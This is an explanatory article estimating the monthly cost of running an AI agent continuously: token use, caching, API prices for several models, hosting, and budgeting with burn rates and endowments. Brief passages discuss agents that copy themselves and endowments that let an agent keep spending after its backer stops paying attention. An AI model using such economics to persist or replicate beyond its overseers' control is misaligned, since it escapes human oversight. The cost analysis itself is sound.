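# The cost of keeping a capable AI agent running continuously

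## What does it mean to keep an AI agent running, and who pays?

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, each time giving it tools, a memory and a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user to type something after each answer, an agent can work for weeks without anyone typing. It answers mail, writes software or looks after a website, and every step uses computing that somebody has to pay for. The amount of computing depends on how often the program calls the model and how large the model is. Its cost depends a great deal on who owns the machine the model runs on.

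### The loop

The model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that developers set during training. Running the trained model on new input is called inference, and it usually happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations at once. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the rest of an agent scaffolding, meaning the tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes, and the code that connects them to the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, makes the same division between the weights and the agent's standing instructions and fixed code.

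Models process and produce text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and most sellers charge by the token. The context is everything the program sends in one call. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to resend any information the agent still needs, and whoever pays for the agent pays for that text again. The rate is usually much lower if the server has processed the text recently, which is called caching.

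In *Building effective agents* (2024), Anthropic described agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" and warned developers that this autonomy means higher costs. A made-up case shows why. A shop's agent receives an email asking where a parcel is. The scaffolding sends the model the agent's instructions, its notes and the email, and the model outputs a request to look up the order. The scaffolding looks it up, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a two-sentence draft reply and a request to send it. The scaffolding sends the reply, adds a confirmation to the context and makes a third call, which produces a short note that nothing remains to be done. By then the shop has paid for the model to process the same instructions, notes and email three times.

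An agent that "never stops" still pauses between computations. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a group of assistants at Northeastern University whose software prompts them about every 30 minutes, even if nobody has written to them, so that they can check email or a calendar. An agent that makes one model call per prompt makes 48 a day, which is a light workload. A steady workload is 720 calls a day, or one every two minutes, and a heavy workload is 2,500 a day, or about one every 35 seconds. Between calls, the model does nothing for that agent. A company that sells calls doesn't charge for this idle time, but a GPU rented for the agent alone costs the same whether it is busy or idle. This explains a good part of the difference in cost between the ways of running an agent.

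### Fifty kilobytes or a terabyte

The Bau Lab's assistants run on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps and tools and keeps it running. A folder of plain text files makes one OpenClaw agent different from another. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the contents: a file of operating instructions, one for persona and tone, one for the agent's name, optional files about its user and things worth remembering, and a log for each day. The program loads the main files into the model's context at the start of every session, up to a default limit of 60,000 characters, or about 15,000 tokens.

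*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026), an essay on agents that copy themselves, puts these defining files at about 50 KB and compares them with the model they depend on. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 TB. An agent with a long history might amount to 1 MB of text, a millionth of that. Over a slow home connection, at 10 megabits a second, the text takes about a second to upload. By the same arithmetic, the weights would take nine days.

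"Keeping an agent running" can mean keeping the folder, a small computer to hold it and an account with a company that runs the model. Or it can mean keeping the model too, on hardware that the agent's backer (the person or organisation paying for it) rents or owns.

Keeping the folder is very cheap. OpenClaw's instructions start with renting a small Linux server from Hetzner, a hosting company, and an earlier version of the guide advertised "OpenClaw 24/7 for ~$5". Prices have risen since then. In the forum thread *Any cheaper alternatives to Hetzner?* one contributor gives €7.19 a month as the starting price of the cheapest line, and the customer who started the thread could not find one of those servers available. eggsyntax points out that free hosting should be enough at the low end. A small server is sufficient because it mostly passes text back and forth, while the heavy calculation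 happens in someone else's data centre. Moving the agent to a new machine is routine administrative work that involves copying the folder, changing a setting, checking that it worked and, if the old conversations matter, copying their database as well.

The 50 KB of files do nothing without a model. Copying the folder costs nothing, but running the copy costs about as much as running the original, because it sends its own tokens to a model that somebody charges for. eggsyntax similarly notes that copying only the text means relying more on outside resources.

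That reliance became expensive for some of Anthropic's customers in April 2026. Many had been running OpenClaw agents on ordinary Claude subscriptions, some at $20 a month. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Anthropic then stopped those subscriptions from powering outside agent tools and required customers to pay by use instead. Anthropic executive Boris Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced increases of up to 50 times what they had been paying. The terms soon changed again. Zed, a code editor company, told its users that from 15 June each Claude plan would include a fixed monthly credit for such use, from $20 to $200, after which requests would either stop or continue at the normal metered price.

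The agents, their files and their work were the same before and after the change. It seems to have been more the end of a subsidy than a price rise, because a flat $20 had never covered what a constantly running agent consumed. But that doesn't much help a backer who had budgeted on the subscription price, which depended on a commercial decision that Anthropic reversed over a weekend.

A backer who hosts the model pays no price per token, but the model must be open-weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download from the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release their best models in this form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about three to six months behind on the most demanding tests of agents, though the gap is narrowing.

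An agent does not always need a terabyte. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model running on the experimenters' own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fill 54 GB. The researchers gave it one software task under twelve combinations of scaffolding and tool interface, and it completed the task in ten. A test of one model on one task can't give a general success rate, but it does show that a model small enough to run locally can drive the agent loop.

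A middle position is to buy calls to an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, which two of the Bau Lab's assistants use. A backer can buy them from any company that hosts the model, and can change sellers without changing the model. With Claude, Anthropic decides who may sell it and on what terms.

### What is on the bill

That leaves a backer with three options. The simplest is to pay for tokens through an API (application programming interface), a connection through which the agent's software sends text to a model that another company runs. The backer then owns none of the system. The second is to rent GPUs from a cloud company by the hour and install an open-weight model on them. If the agent is to be always available, the backer pays for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. Whether renting is a good deal depends on utilisation, the share of the paid-for capacity that does useful work. The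 third is to buy the hardware, which means paying most of the cost up front and then paying for electricity and repairs.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write an agent's running cost over any period as a sum of five items:

running cost = inference + tools + cloud server and storage + transaction fees + failures and retries

Inference is nearly always the largest cost. OpenClaw's documentation on spending describes replies and tool calls, each of which uses the model, as the primary source of usage. Web search and searching the agent's memory can add separate charges. Transaction fees in this formula are the cost of paying in cryptocurrency, so a backer with a credit card can mostly ignore them. Retries also cost money, since a call that achieves nothing costs as much as one that works. They are already included in the inference bill, so anyone using the formula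 has to be careful not to count them twice.

If the backer owns the hardware, its purchase price counts as an inference cost, spread over the months the machine lasts. The formula also leaves out human labour, meaning the hours someone spends setting up the agent and working out why it failed. A company would have to count those hours, though a hobbyist may not.

*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) reports actual costs of between $305 and $405 a month for a coding agent that worked continuously on two live software systems early in the year. Three flat-rate model subscriptions made up $240 of that, automated code review about $15, computing for tests $50 to $100, and outside data up to $50. The proportions are probably more useful than the total, because the subscription prices reflect what sellers chose to charge heavy users in March 2026, and a month later Anthropic was already reconsidering what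 to charge some of those users.

Qu and colleagues report that MiniMax, the developer of a model called M2.5, puts the model's operating cost at about a dollar an hour under certain configurations. Without a subscription, running it around the clock would therefore cost roughly $720 a month, or $8,760 a year. This is a vendor's figure for a favourable set-up, and an agent that calls its model twice an hour would cost far less. Still, compared with the price of a $5 server, it suggests that most of the money goes to the model.

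### Backers, burn rates and endowments

Qu and colleagues sort agents partly by who covers the cost. At the lowest of their four levels, an agent is "sponsor-bound", meaning that a person or company provides its accounts, computing and means of payment. An agent becomes self-funding when it controls its own money and its expected revenue at least covers its running cost.

There is little evidence that agents can pass this test. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. At a dollar an hour, running an agent for a week costs $168, so this one would have covered its costs that week if the report is accurate. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the work is good enough. The index does not subtract the cost of the tokens, and Qu and colleagues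 say the field lacks good tests that measure revenue and cost together.

An agent doesn't need to earn money if someone is willing to pay its bills. Many people doubt that agents will keep themselves going because they cost more than they can earn. Qu and colleagues accept this for the near term, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a backer. People pay every month for plenty of things that bring in nothing, such as a boat or a hobby website, and an agent could easily be one of them. Such an agent is limited by the size of its bill relative to its backer's means. The cost therefore matters for safety, because it does much to determine how many of these agents there can be and how much outside support each one needs. At $10 a month, almost anyone with an internet connection could keep an agent running for any reason or none, whereas at $10,000 a month the possible backers are companies and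 a few rich enthusiasts.

Three terms from business finance help here. The burn rate is what the agent spends in a month, less anything it earns. An endowment is a sum set aside at the start to pay its future bills. The runway is how long the money lasts:

runway = endowment ÷ burn rate

An agent that costs $720 a month and earns nothing can run for nearly 14 months on an endowment of $10,000, ignoring interest and price changes. If it earns $200 a month, its burn rate falls to $520 and its runway grows to 19 months. If the running cost halves to $360, the agent with no income lasts about 28 months, twice as long as before. The agent that earns $200 has a burn rate of only $160, so its runway grows from 19 months to more than five years. An agent with some income, even far less than it needs to support itself, therefore gains more from falling prices than an agent with none, and loses more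 when prices rise.

An endowment also lets the backer pay in advance and decide only once, so the agent can go on spending after they have lost interest in it, until the money runs out. A backer who pays monthly gets a regular reminder that the agent exists and can end the arrangement in any month.

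## How many tokens does an agent that never stops use?

An agent's token use depends on how often it calls the model and how much text goes into each call. Output is a small part of the total because the scaffolding resends the whole context with each call. In published counts from working agents, input has been at least thirty times as large as output.

### A ten-step run

*Estimate the Cost of Running AI Agents*, a guide from the software hosting company Railway, gives the example of an agent that makes ten calls to a model to finish a job. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, and each step adds about 2,000 more, such as the text of a web page or an error message, until the tenth call sends 20,000. The average call sends 11,000 tokens, so the run uses 110,000 tokens of input. The model produces 500 tokens per call, or 5,000 in all. Of the input tokens, 20,000 are new text and 90,000 repeat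 text sent in earlier calls.

If every step adds the same amount, the total is:

total input = n × c + g × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Here n is the number of calls, c is the number of tokens in the context at the start, and g is the number each call adds. If c and g are both 2,000, ten calls use 110,000 input tokens and a hundred calls use 10.1 million. Making ten times as many calls takes about 92 times as much input because the second part of the formula grows with the square of n. Output grows only tenfold, to 50,000 tokens.

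Agents commonly run for a hundred steps. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), agents' conversations averaged 112 turns in October, compared with 6 for people's. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy calls to models from many companies, so its records cover many kinds of agent.

Output tokens usually cost about five times as much as input tokens, but input still accounts for most of the cost of the ten-step run. At Railway's example prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the run costs about 40 cents, of which 33 cents is for input.

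*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) measured the same imbalance in agents that do a construction company's accounts. Each of three open-weight models attempted forty tasks, such as coding invoices and checking payroll forms, five times. Over its 200 runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 used 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, so about 97% of its tokens were input, and the total cost was $2.98. At the list prices of three Claude models, the same number of tokens would have cost about $12, $35 or $57, before any savings from caching.

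The choice of model also affected how many tokens a task took. With the same tools and scaffolding, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 51,000 tokens a run, Qwen3-235B 24,000 and Qwen2.5-72B 13,000. DeepSeek succeeded most often, on 67% of attempts, compared with 45% for Qwen3 and 54% for Qwen2.5, but forty tasks are too few to rank the models confidently. Two other models used only about 2,000 tokens a run because they never produced a working tool call.

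### Summaries and caching

A backer can stop the context from growing by having the scaffolding replace old steps with a summary. If the scaffolding does this in the hundred-call run whenever the context reaches 20,000 tokens, and continues from a fresh context of 2,000, the run amounts to ten runs of ten calls. It then uses 1.1 million input tokens, plus a little for writing the summaries, instead of 10.1 million. However, summaries lose detail, and an agent may have to repeat a search because the summary left out the result.

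Caching makes repeated text cheaper to process without removing any of it. A model's calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can save the results and reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the match has to be exact from the first token. If one character changes near the beginning, the server has to reprocess everything after it.

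Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price for text it writes to the cache, and a tenth of the normal price for text it reads back. In the ten-step run, the server writes 20,000 tokens to the cache and reads 90,000 from it. That costs as much as 34,000 tokens at the normal price (25,000 for writing and 9,000 for reading), instead of 110,000. At Railway's example prices, and with output included, caching cuts the cost of the run by 56%, from about 40 cents to about 18.

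The same calculation for the hundred-call run gives the equivalent of 1.24 million full-price tokens, down from 10.1 million, so caching alone saves nearly as much as summarising alone. Using both brings the input down to about 340,000, even though the server must refill the cache after every summary.

Experiments have found savings of about this size. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) covers 500 agent sessions with 10,000-token instructions, run on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caching cut the API bill by 41% to 80%. Caching only the fixed instructions, not the changing conversation, improved cost and speed most consistently.

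Agents now get most of their input at the cached price. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) puts the cached share of all agent tokens at just under 90% in September, up from about 60% in January. A million agent tokens on Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $0.51 when 87% come from the cache, and would cost $2.08 without caching. OpenRouter's $0.51 excludes the surcharge for writing to the cache, which would add about $0.06 at Anthropic's rate.

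A backer can easily lose this saving without noticing. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 caching faults that developers had found and fixed in ten popular open-source agent programs, 39 of them in OpenClaw. In 108 cases the fault caused no error. The model still gave correct answers, but the bill or the response time went up. PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about one's own documents, put the current time, down to a fraction of a second, at the front of its instructions, so no two calls began with the same text and the cache never worked. The developer fixed it by giving the model only the date. In Hermes Agent, one component reassembled the instructions on every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. OpenClaw removed old images from the conversation after three turns, and each removal changed the earlier text and forced the server to rebuild the cache.

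Caches also expire. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts at no charge whenever a request uses the cached text. An agent that calls the model every two minutes can therefore keep its cache indefinitely. If an agent calls only every half hour, its cache expires between calls, and with caching switched on in its scaffolding, the backer pays the 25% surcharge to store text that no later call will use. Even a busy agent can lose its cache while it waits ten minutes for software tests to finish. The five minutes also include the time the model spends writing, so after a four-minute response the agent has about one minute left to start its next request.

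Anthropic will store the text for an hour instead, for twice the normal input price. Three half-hourly calls then cost 2.2 times the price of sending the unchanged text once (2 for the first and 0.1 for each of the others), rather than 3 times. A mostly idle agent can therefore benefit from caching, but only if someone knows about the option and chooses it.

### Waking up to find nothing to do

Every half hour, OpenClaw sent the model a prompt called a heartbeat, which contained the agent's context and an instruction to go through a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the model produced a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw deleted before anyone saw it. The backer still paid for the whole context, because the model had to process it before producing the acknowledgement.

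Token use depends mainly on whether the heartbeat is set to run in the agent's main conversation or in a fresh session. By default, it ran in the main conversation and carried the full history, which OpenClaw puts at about 100,000 tokens. A heartbeat in a fresh session needs only 2,000 to 5,000. At 1,440 heartbeats a month, the default used about 144 million input tokens, while fresh sessions would use between 3 and 7 million. OpenClaw also skipped the call if the checklist existed but was empty.

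Notebookcheck's *From hype to wallet drain* (February 2026) describes a user who left the default half-hourly heartbeat on. Each heartbeat sent 120,000 tokens to Claude Opus and cost about $0.75. The user spent $18.75 in one night on roughly 25 heartbeats, mostly to check whether it was daytime. At that rate, the heartbeats alone would cost about $250 a week. The price works out to $6.25 per million tokens, exactly 1.25 times the $5 per million that Opus input cost at the time. If that isn't a coincidence, the user was paying extra each time to fill a cache that expired 25 minutes before the next heartbeat.

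OpenClaw has since replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. But a new installation still comes with a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation, so the expensive arrangement is still the default. A backer who only wants the agent to answer mail could avoid most of this expense with a few lines of ordinary code that check the mailbox without using tokens and call the model only when a message arrives. However, an agent set up this way never starts anything on its own, and people usually keep an agent running so that it can.

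### The light, steady and heavy workloads

Three reference workloads cover the range from an assistant that mostly waits to a coding agent that hardly pauses.

| | Light | Steady | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 48 | 720 | 2,500 |
| Context per call (tokens) | 20,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Output per call (tokens) | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| Share of input from cache | none | 90% | 90% |
| Input a month (tokens) | 29 million | 1.1 billion | 6 billion |
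| Output a month (tokens) | 0.7 million | 11 million | 60 million |

The light agent's 20,000 tokens can hold OpenClaw's standing files, which can take up about 15,000, and a short checklist, but not a long conversation. If it carried 100,000 tokens of history, as OpenClaw's heartbeats did by default, it would use five times as many tokens. None of its input comes from a cache, because the cache expires after five minutes by default, long before the next call. That assumption is somewhat pessimistic for a backer who pays for the one-hour cache.

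The steady agent works through a queue, such as a shop's support mailbox. The heavy agent writes and reviews software, so its contexts are long and full of code. Over a year, the light agent uses about 350 million input tokens, the steady one 13 billion and the heavy one 73 billion.

The heavy agent takes in about 208 times as many tokens as the light one, but its input costs 40 times as much if a cached token costs a tenth of a fresh one. At that rate, a month of heavy input costs as much as 1.14 billion full-price tokens and a month of steady input as much as 205 million, while light input stays at 29 million. Anthropic's surcharge for writing to the cache could add up to 13% to the steady and heavy figures.

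These sums depend heavily on the share of input that comes from the cache. At 60%, about the average for agents on OpenRouter in January, the steady agent's input would cost as much as 497 million full-price tokens, more than twice as much as at 90%. With no caching, it would cost about five times as much as at 90%.

### How the workloads compare with real agents

The heavy workload closely follows a bill that Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, made public in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that his three-person team kept roughly 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running in the cloud. In 30 days the agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, which cost $1,305,088.81. OpenAI, where Steinberger works, paid the bill. The agents reviewed proposed changes to OpenClaw's code, looked for security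 holes, merged duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes.

Each request used about 79,000 tokens on average. Each agent made about 2,500 requests a day and used 6 billion tokens over the month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost at about $13,000 per agent. Much of that paid for a "fast mode", which gives quicker responses at a much higher price. Steinberger said that turning it off would reduce the bill to around $300,000, or $3,000 per agent. The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI* reports that he put the saving at 70%, which would leave about $3,900 per agent.

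At $300,000, the tokens would have cost about 50 cents per million. A leading model would be hard to get at that price unless most of the input came from a cache, so the bill fits the 90% assumption reasonably well. The bill is weaker evidence of how many tokens a typical coding agent uses. Steinberger described the project as an attempt to see how people would build software if tokens cost nothing, and someone spending their own money would probably have run fewer agents or given them less to do. The count of 100 agents is also approximate, and the average doesn't show whether an agent that reviewed code all day used more tokens than one that waited for a meeting to start.

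The heavy agent's requests are about as large as the average agent's on OpenRouter, while the steady and light agents' requests are smaller. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter used 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person and slightly more than the 80,800 in the heavy workload. Input made up 99% of the agents' tokens, which leaves about 860 tokens of output per request, compared with 800 in the heavy workload.

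The number of calls is harder to check. OpenRouter reports a median gap of 8.5 seconds between an agent's requests. At that pace, the heavy agent would make its 2,500 calls in about six hours, and the steady agent would finish in less than two. An agent that ran at that pace all day would make over 10,000 calls and, at 86,200 tokens each, use about 26 billion tokens a month, more than four times the heavy workload. Few agents probably run this continuously, since most have to wait for people or other software. The gap may also be misleading, because OpenRouter measures it per API key (the password that identifies a customer's software), and several agents can share one key.

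OpenRouter uses the same keys to estimate how much of its traffic comes from agents. It scores each key on seven signals, such as how often it calls tools and how quickly requests follow one another, and labels those with high scores "agentic". The label describes behaviour, so a key can count as agentic even if a person is closely supervising the work. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts their share of tokens in October 2025 at 8%. It reached 19% in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. That month agentic keys sent only 21% of requests, so their requests were much larger on average than those from other keys. They accounted for 54% of spending, less than their share of tokens, because most of those tokens were cheap.

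OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's inference, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, and its customers are mostly developers. A single program can also shift its averages. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* attributes about a fifth of the agent traffic in August to Hermes Agent. OpenRouter calculates the cached share by volume, so the busiest agents largely determine it. An assistant that wakes twice an hour could have a far lower cached share without visibly changing the overall figure.

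There is less evidence on small agents, and some of it suggests that their usage grows. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a machine-learning researcher describes an OpenClaw agent that ran on a small computer in an office. It sent a morning briefing, answered voice messages and helped with research. In one week it used more than $400 worth of Claude. The researcher says this was because every new session began with a large context of memories, persona and tools, and the program kept starting several helper agents in parallel. The agent was set up as a personal assistant with a timer, much like the light agent, but its owner kept giving it things to do until midnight.

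At the other extreme, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in June that the company's top token user used about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is as many as 16 or 17 heavy agents use. Steinberger's bill from a few weeks earlier covered six times as many tokens, so Altman presumably wasn't counting his team's agents as one user.

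None of the three workloads allows for failed runs or growth in the context. Railway estimates that if 10% of runs fail and the software retries each one three times, the token bill rises by roughly 30%. Agents also tend to collect tools, instructions and memory files, which gradually increase the input per run over the months. If the steady agent's context grew from 50,000 to 60,000 tokens, it would use another 216 million input tokens a month for the same number of calls.

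## What does it cost to run the agent through a paid API?

A steady agent, which calls its model every two minutes, costs about $1,490 a month on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in December 2026. The same calls to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from China, cost about $31. Both figures come from multiplying the tokens in each call by the seller's list prices:

monthly cost = 30 × calls per day × (cached input × its price + new input × its price + output × its price)

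The token amounts are per call, and replacing 30 with 365 gives the cost for a year.

### List prices in late 2026

Two closed models (Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol) and two open-weight models (Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) cover most of the range. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $0.30 | $15 |
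| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the GPT-6.1 Sol prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, cost the same per token as Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model at the time.

DeepSeek's prices depend on the time of day. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells AI computing, gives the off-peak prices in the table and says they double at peak. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is the working day in Beijing. Peak prices therefore apply for 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so running an agent continuously costs about 21% more on average than it would at off-peak prices. The costs below include this increase.

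### The three workloads

| Cost per month (per year) | Light | Steady | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $259 ($3,154) | $1,490 ($18,133) | $8,280 ($100,740) |
| Kimi K3 | $97 ($1,183) | $778 ($9,461) | $4,320 ($52,560) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $65 ($788) | $421 ($5,125) | $2,340 ($28,470) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $6 ($70) | $31 ($376) | $172 ($2,091) |

Each call by the steady agent on Fable sends 50,000 tokens and produces 500 tokens of output. The 45,000 tokens that come from the cache cost 0.9 cents, the 5,000 new ones cost 4 cents, and the output costs 2 cents, for a total of 6.9 cents. At 720 calls a day, the agent makes 21,600 calls in 30 days, which cost $1,490.

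Cached input is much cheaper than uncached input on Fable, so the agent's cost depends heavily on caching. Without it, the same agent would cost $9,072 a month, about six times as much as with 90% of its input cached. With 60% cached, it would cost $4,018 a month.

The price of cached input can also matter more than the headline prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of new input and $50 per million of output, both 25% more than Fable. But its cached input costs $1 per million, five times Fable's price. A steady agent would therefore cost $2,592 a month on Astra, 74% more than on Fable.

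The table leaves out the 25% surcharge that Anthropic and OpenAI charge for writing new text to the cache. On Fable, it would add about $216 a month to the steady agent's bill and $1,200 to the heavy agent's, or 14%. On GPT-6.1 Sol, it would add 13%. Kimi's *Model Pricing* says that Moonshot also bills cache writes separately for its K3 models.

Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. The open-weight Kimi K3 costs almost twice as much as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol in every workload except the light one, where it costs 50% more. A steady agent would cost about $26 a month on GPT-6 Luna, a small closed model from OpenAI, which is slightly less than on the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A backer with $30 a month could run the agent on either, though the two models may differ in capability.

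A backer who picks an open-weight model can choose among sellers. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, by Merge, a company that routes customers' calls to many hosts, lists nine sellers of that model. The steady agent would cost about $24 a month at DeepInfra, which was running a 30% promotion, and about $75 at Baseten. Baseten matches DeepSeek's peak prices for new input and output but charges $0.03 for cached input, five times DeepSeek's peak price.

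Sellers also offer discounts for work that can wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for batches of requests that the company can process in its own time, and Moonshot charges 60% of the normal price for batches. An agent can rarely use these discounts because it needs the result of each call before making the next. Anthropic doesn't offer the batch discount on its own service for running agents.

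### Cheaper ways to run a light agent

The light agent makes one-fifteenth as many calls as the steady agent, but on Fable it costs more than one-sixth as much because none of its input comes from the cache. Two changes would lower its cost.

One way to lower the bill is to pay for a longer cache. OpenAI sells a 12-hour cache write for 2.5 times the normal input price. If 15,000 of the light agent's 20,000 tokens are files that never change, the backer could store them twice and read them back 46 times each day. On GPT-6.1 Sol, this would cut the monthly bill from $65 to about $28.

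The other is to do the day's work in one sitting. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through about 90 simulated days of news and had them keep a set of forecasts up to date. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, took 3,700 turns in one run, or a little over 40 per simulated day, close to the light agent's 48 calls. The simulation moved to the next day as soon as the agent was ready, so the agent never had to wait half an hour for something to happen.

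A real agent can't make news arrive sooner, but it can save up its tasks and do them together. If the light agent made its 48 calls one after another every morning and got 90% of its input from the cache, it would cost about $57 a month on Fable instead of $259. But it would answer its mail only once a day, which may be fine for a research assistant but too slow for a shop.

### Servers, searches and GPUs

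A small rented server for the scaffolding costs about €7 a month. That is negligible for a heavy agent on Fable, but for a light agent on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the server costs more than the model.

Model companies will also run the agent's software themselves. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent is active on its managed service, and nothing while the agent waits for a message. An agent that was active all month would pay $58. If the agent only needs somewhere to run code, Anthropic gives each customer 1,550 free container hours a month, enough for two containers that never stop, and then charges $0.05 an hour. (A container is a small, isolated computer that exists only in software.)

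OpenAI charges for containers by memory size. A 1 GB container costs $0.03 per 20 minutes. If always on, it costs $65 a month, and a 64 GB container costs $4,147. A backer whose agent needs a large machine all day would probably do better to rent an ordinary server.

Storage adds little to the cost of an agent that consists of a few text files. OpenAI's searchable file storage is free for the first gigabyte and then costs $0.10 per gigabyte per day, so storing 10 GB of documents would cost $27 a month.

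Web searches add more to the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand searches, plus the cost of the tokens each search returns. If the steady agent searches the web on one call in ten, it makes 2,160 searches a month, which cost about $22. That adds 1.5% to the bill on Fable, but more than two thirds on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Inference is usually the largest part of an agent's running cost, as Qu and colleagues assume, but with the cheapest models the server and searches together can cost about as much as inference.

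Some tools cost money even when the agent doesn't use them, because every call to the model has to include their descriptions. Anthropic's browser tools take up about 6,600 tokens. On Fable, without caching, they would add $76 a month to the light agent's bill even if it never opened a web page. What the agent reads also counts as input. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a long research paper in PDF form, so reading such a paper for the first time costs a dollar on Fable.

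The largest extra cost arises when the agent's task itself needs a GPU. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to rebuild three AI biology tools from their published descriptions. Each agent had 12 hours on one Nvidia A10, a modest data-centre GPU, to write and train its own version. The model's tokens and the GPU together cost an average of $12.73 per attempt for the tool that designs molecules, $19.22 for the one that designs protein sequences and $31.24 for the one that generates protein structures.

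If the GPU rented for about a dollar an hour, a full 12-hour attempt would include $12 of GPU time. That is more than half of the average cost across the three tools, and about as much as the model costs. An agent doing this kind of work continuously could make 60 attempts a month, for between $760 and $1,900. A cheaper model would reduce only the model cost, and it could increase the GPU cost if it needed more attempts to get the training right.

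### What real work has cost

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that uses AI agents to translate numerical analysis textbooks into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One run through an API lasted 13 hours and cost about $1,300. By the paper's calculation, a month at that rate would cost about $70,000.

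The run cost $100 an hour, nearly nine times the $11.50 an hour for the heavy agent on Fable. The project divides its work among many agents. Some list a chapter's claims, others write each claim in Lean, and others review the statements or look for proofs. The $70,000 is therefore probably the price of running a team of agents continuously, and a single agent would cost less.

The paper also describes a smaller experiment and reports its token counts as well as its cost, so we can use it to test the formula. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol each tried to formalise the first two parts of a probability textbook.

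| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | 3 h 50 min | 1 h 32 min |
| Input tokens | 392 million | 130 million |
| Share of input from cache | 97% | 98% |
| Output tokens | 0.66 million | 0.66 million |
| Cost | $4.24 | $26.68 (estimate) |

At list prices, the formula gives $25.56 for GPT-6.1 Sol, within 5% of the paper's estimate. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it gives $3.24 off-peak and $6.49 at peak. The actual charge of $4.24 falls between the two, perhaps because part of the work ran during peak hours.

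GPT-6.1 Sol cost about six times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in this experiment, compared with the nearly 14 times expected from the table of workloads. DeepSeek's model needed three times as many input tokens for the same chapters, which cancelled more than half of its price advantage. It also left one claim unproved, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol proved a precise version of that claim after someone clarified it. The ratio of six is rough, because the two set-ups differed in other ways, including how much help the operators gave, and the costs leave out the operators' time. Still, a backer who chooses a cheap model will probably save less than the difference in price per token suggests.

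Other tests also showed that a much lower price per token can save little per task. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on a set of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. K3 saved only 10% per task, although its prices per token were 40% to 50% lower. But some models with low token prices are also cheap per task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost just $0.04.

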